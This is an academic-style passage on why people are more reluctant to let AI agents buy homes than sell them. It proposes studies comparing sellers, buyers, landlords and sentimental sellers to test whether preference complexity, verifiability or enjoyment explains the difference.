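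Comparing home sellers with home buyers is a better test than most of why people are reluctant to delegate, because both deal with the same house and price, and neither can easily undo the sale. Abdollahpouri and colleagues say that a home purchase needs human oversight because its stakes are high, even if the buyer's preferences are fairly well specified. But if stakes alone explained the reluctance, sellers would be about as reluctant as buyers. None of the studies and surveys above compares the two groups.

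Researchers could start with people who are selling one home and buying another, so that each person's general attitude to AI is the same for both decisions. They could offer each person one agent authorized to accept any bid above a chosen price and another authorized to buy any home that meets a written description. If people used the first and refused the second, one explanation would be that preferences about homes have more dimensions than preferences about bids. Other explanations would be that a price is easier to verify than whether a house will be pleasant to live in, and that many people enjoy viewing houses more than comparing bids.

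Two less typical groups would help to separate these causes. A landlord buying a house purely for the rental return has a preference nearly as simple as an ordinary seller's. A seller who wants the house to go to a family that will look after the garden has a more complicated preference, but still doesn't have to live with the result or give up any pleasant viewings. If these sellers are more reluctant to use an agent than sellers who only want the money, and landlords are less reluctant than people buying a home to live in, dimension explains the reluctance better than the difference between buying and selling does. The researchers would still have to check that the sentimental sellers aren't just more attached to making the decision themselves.
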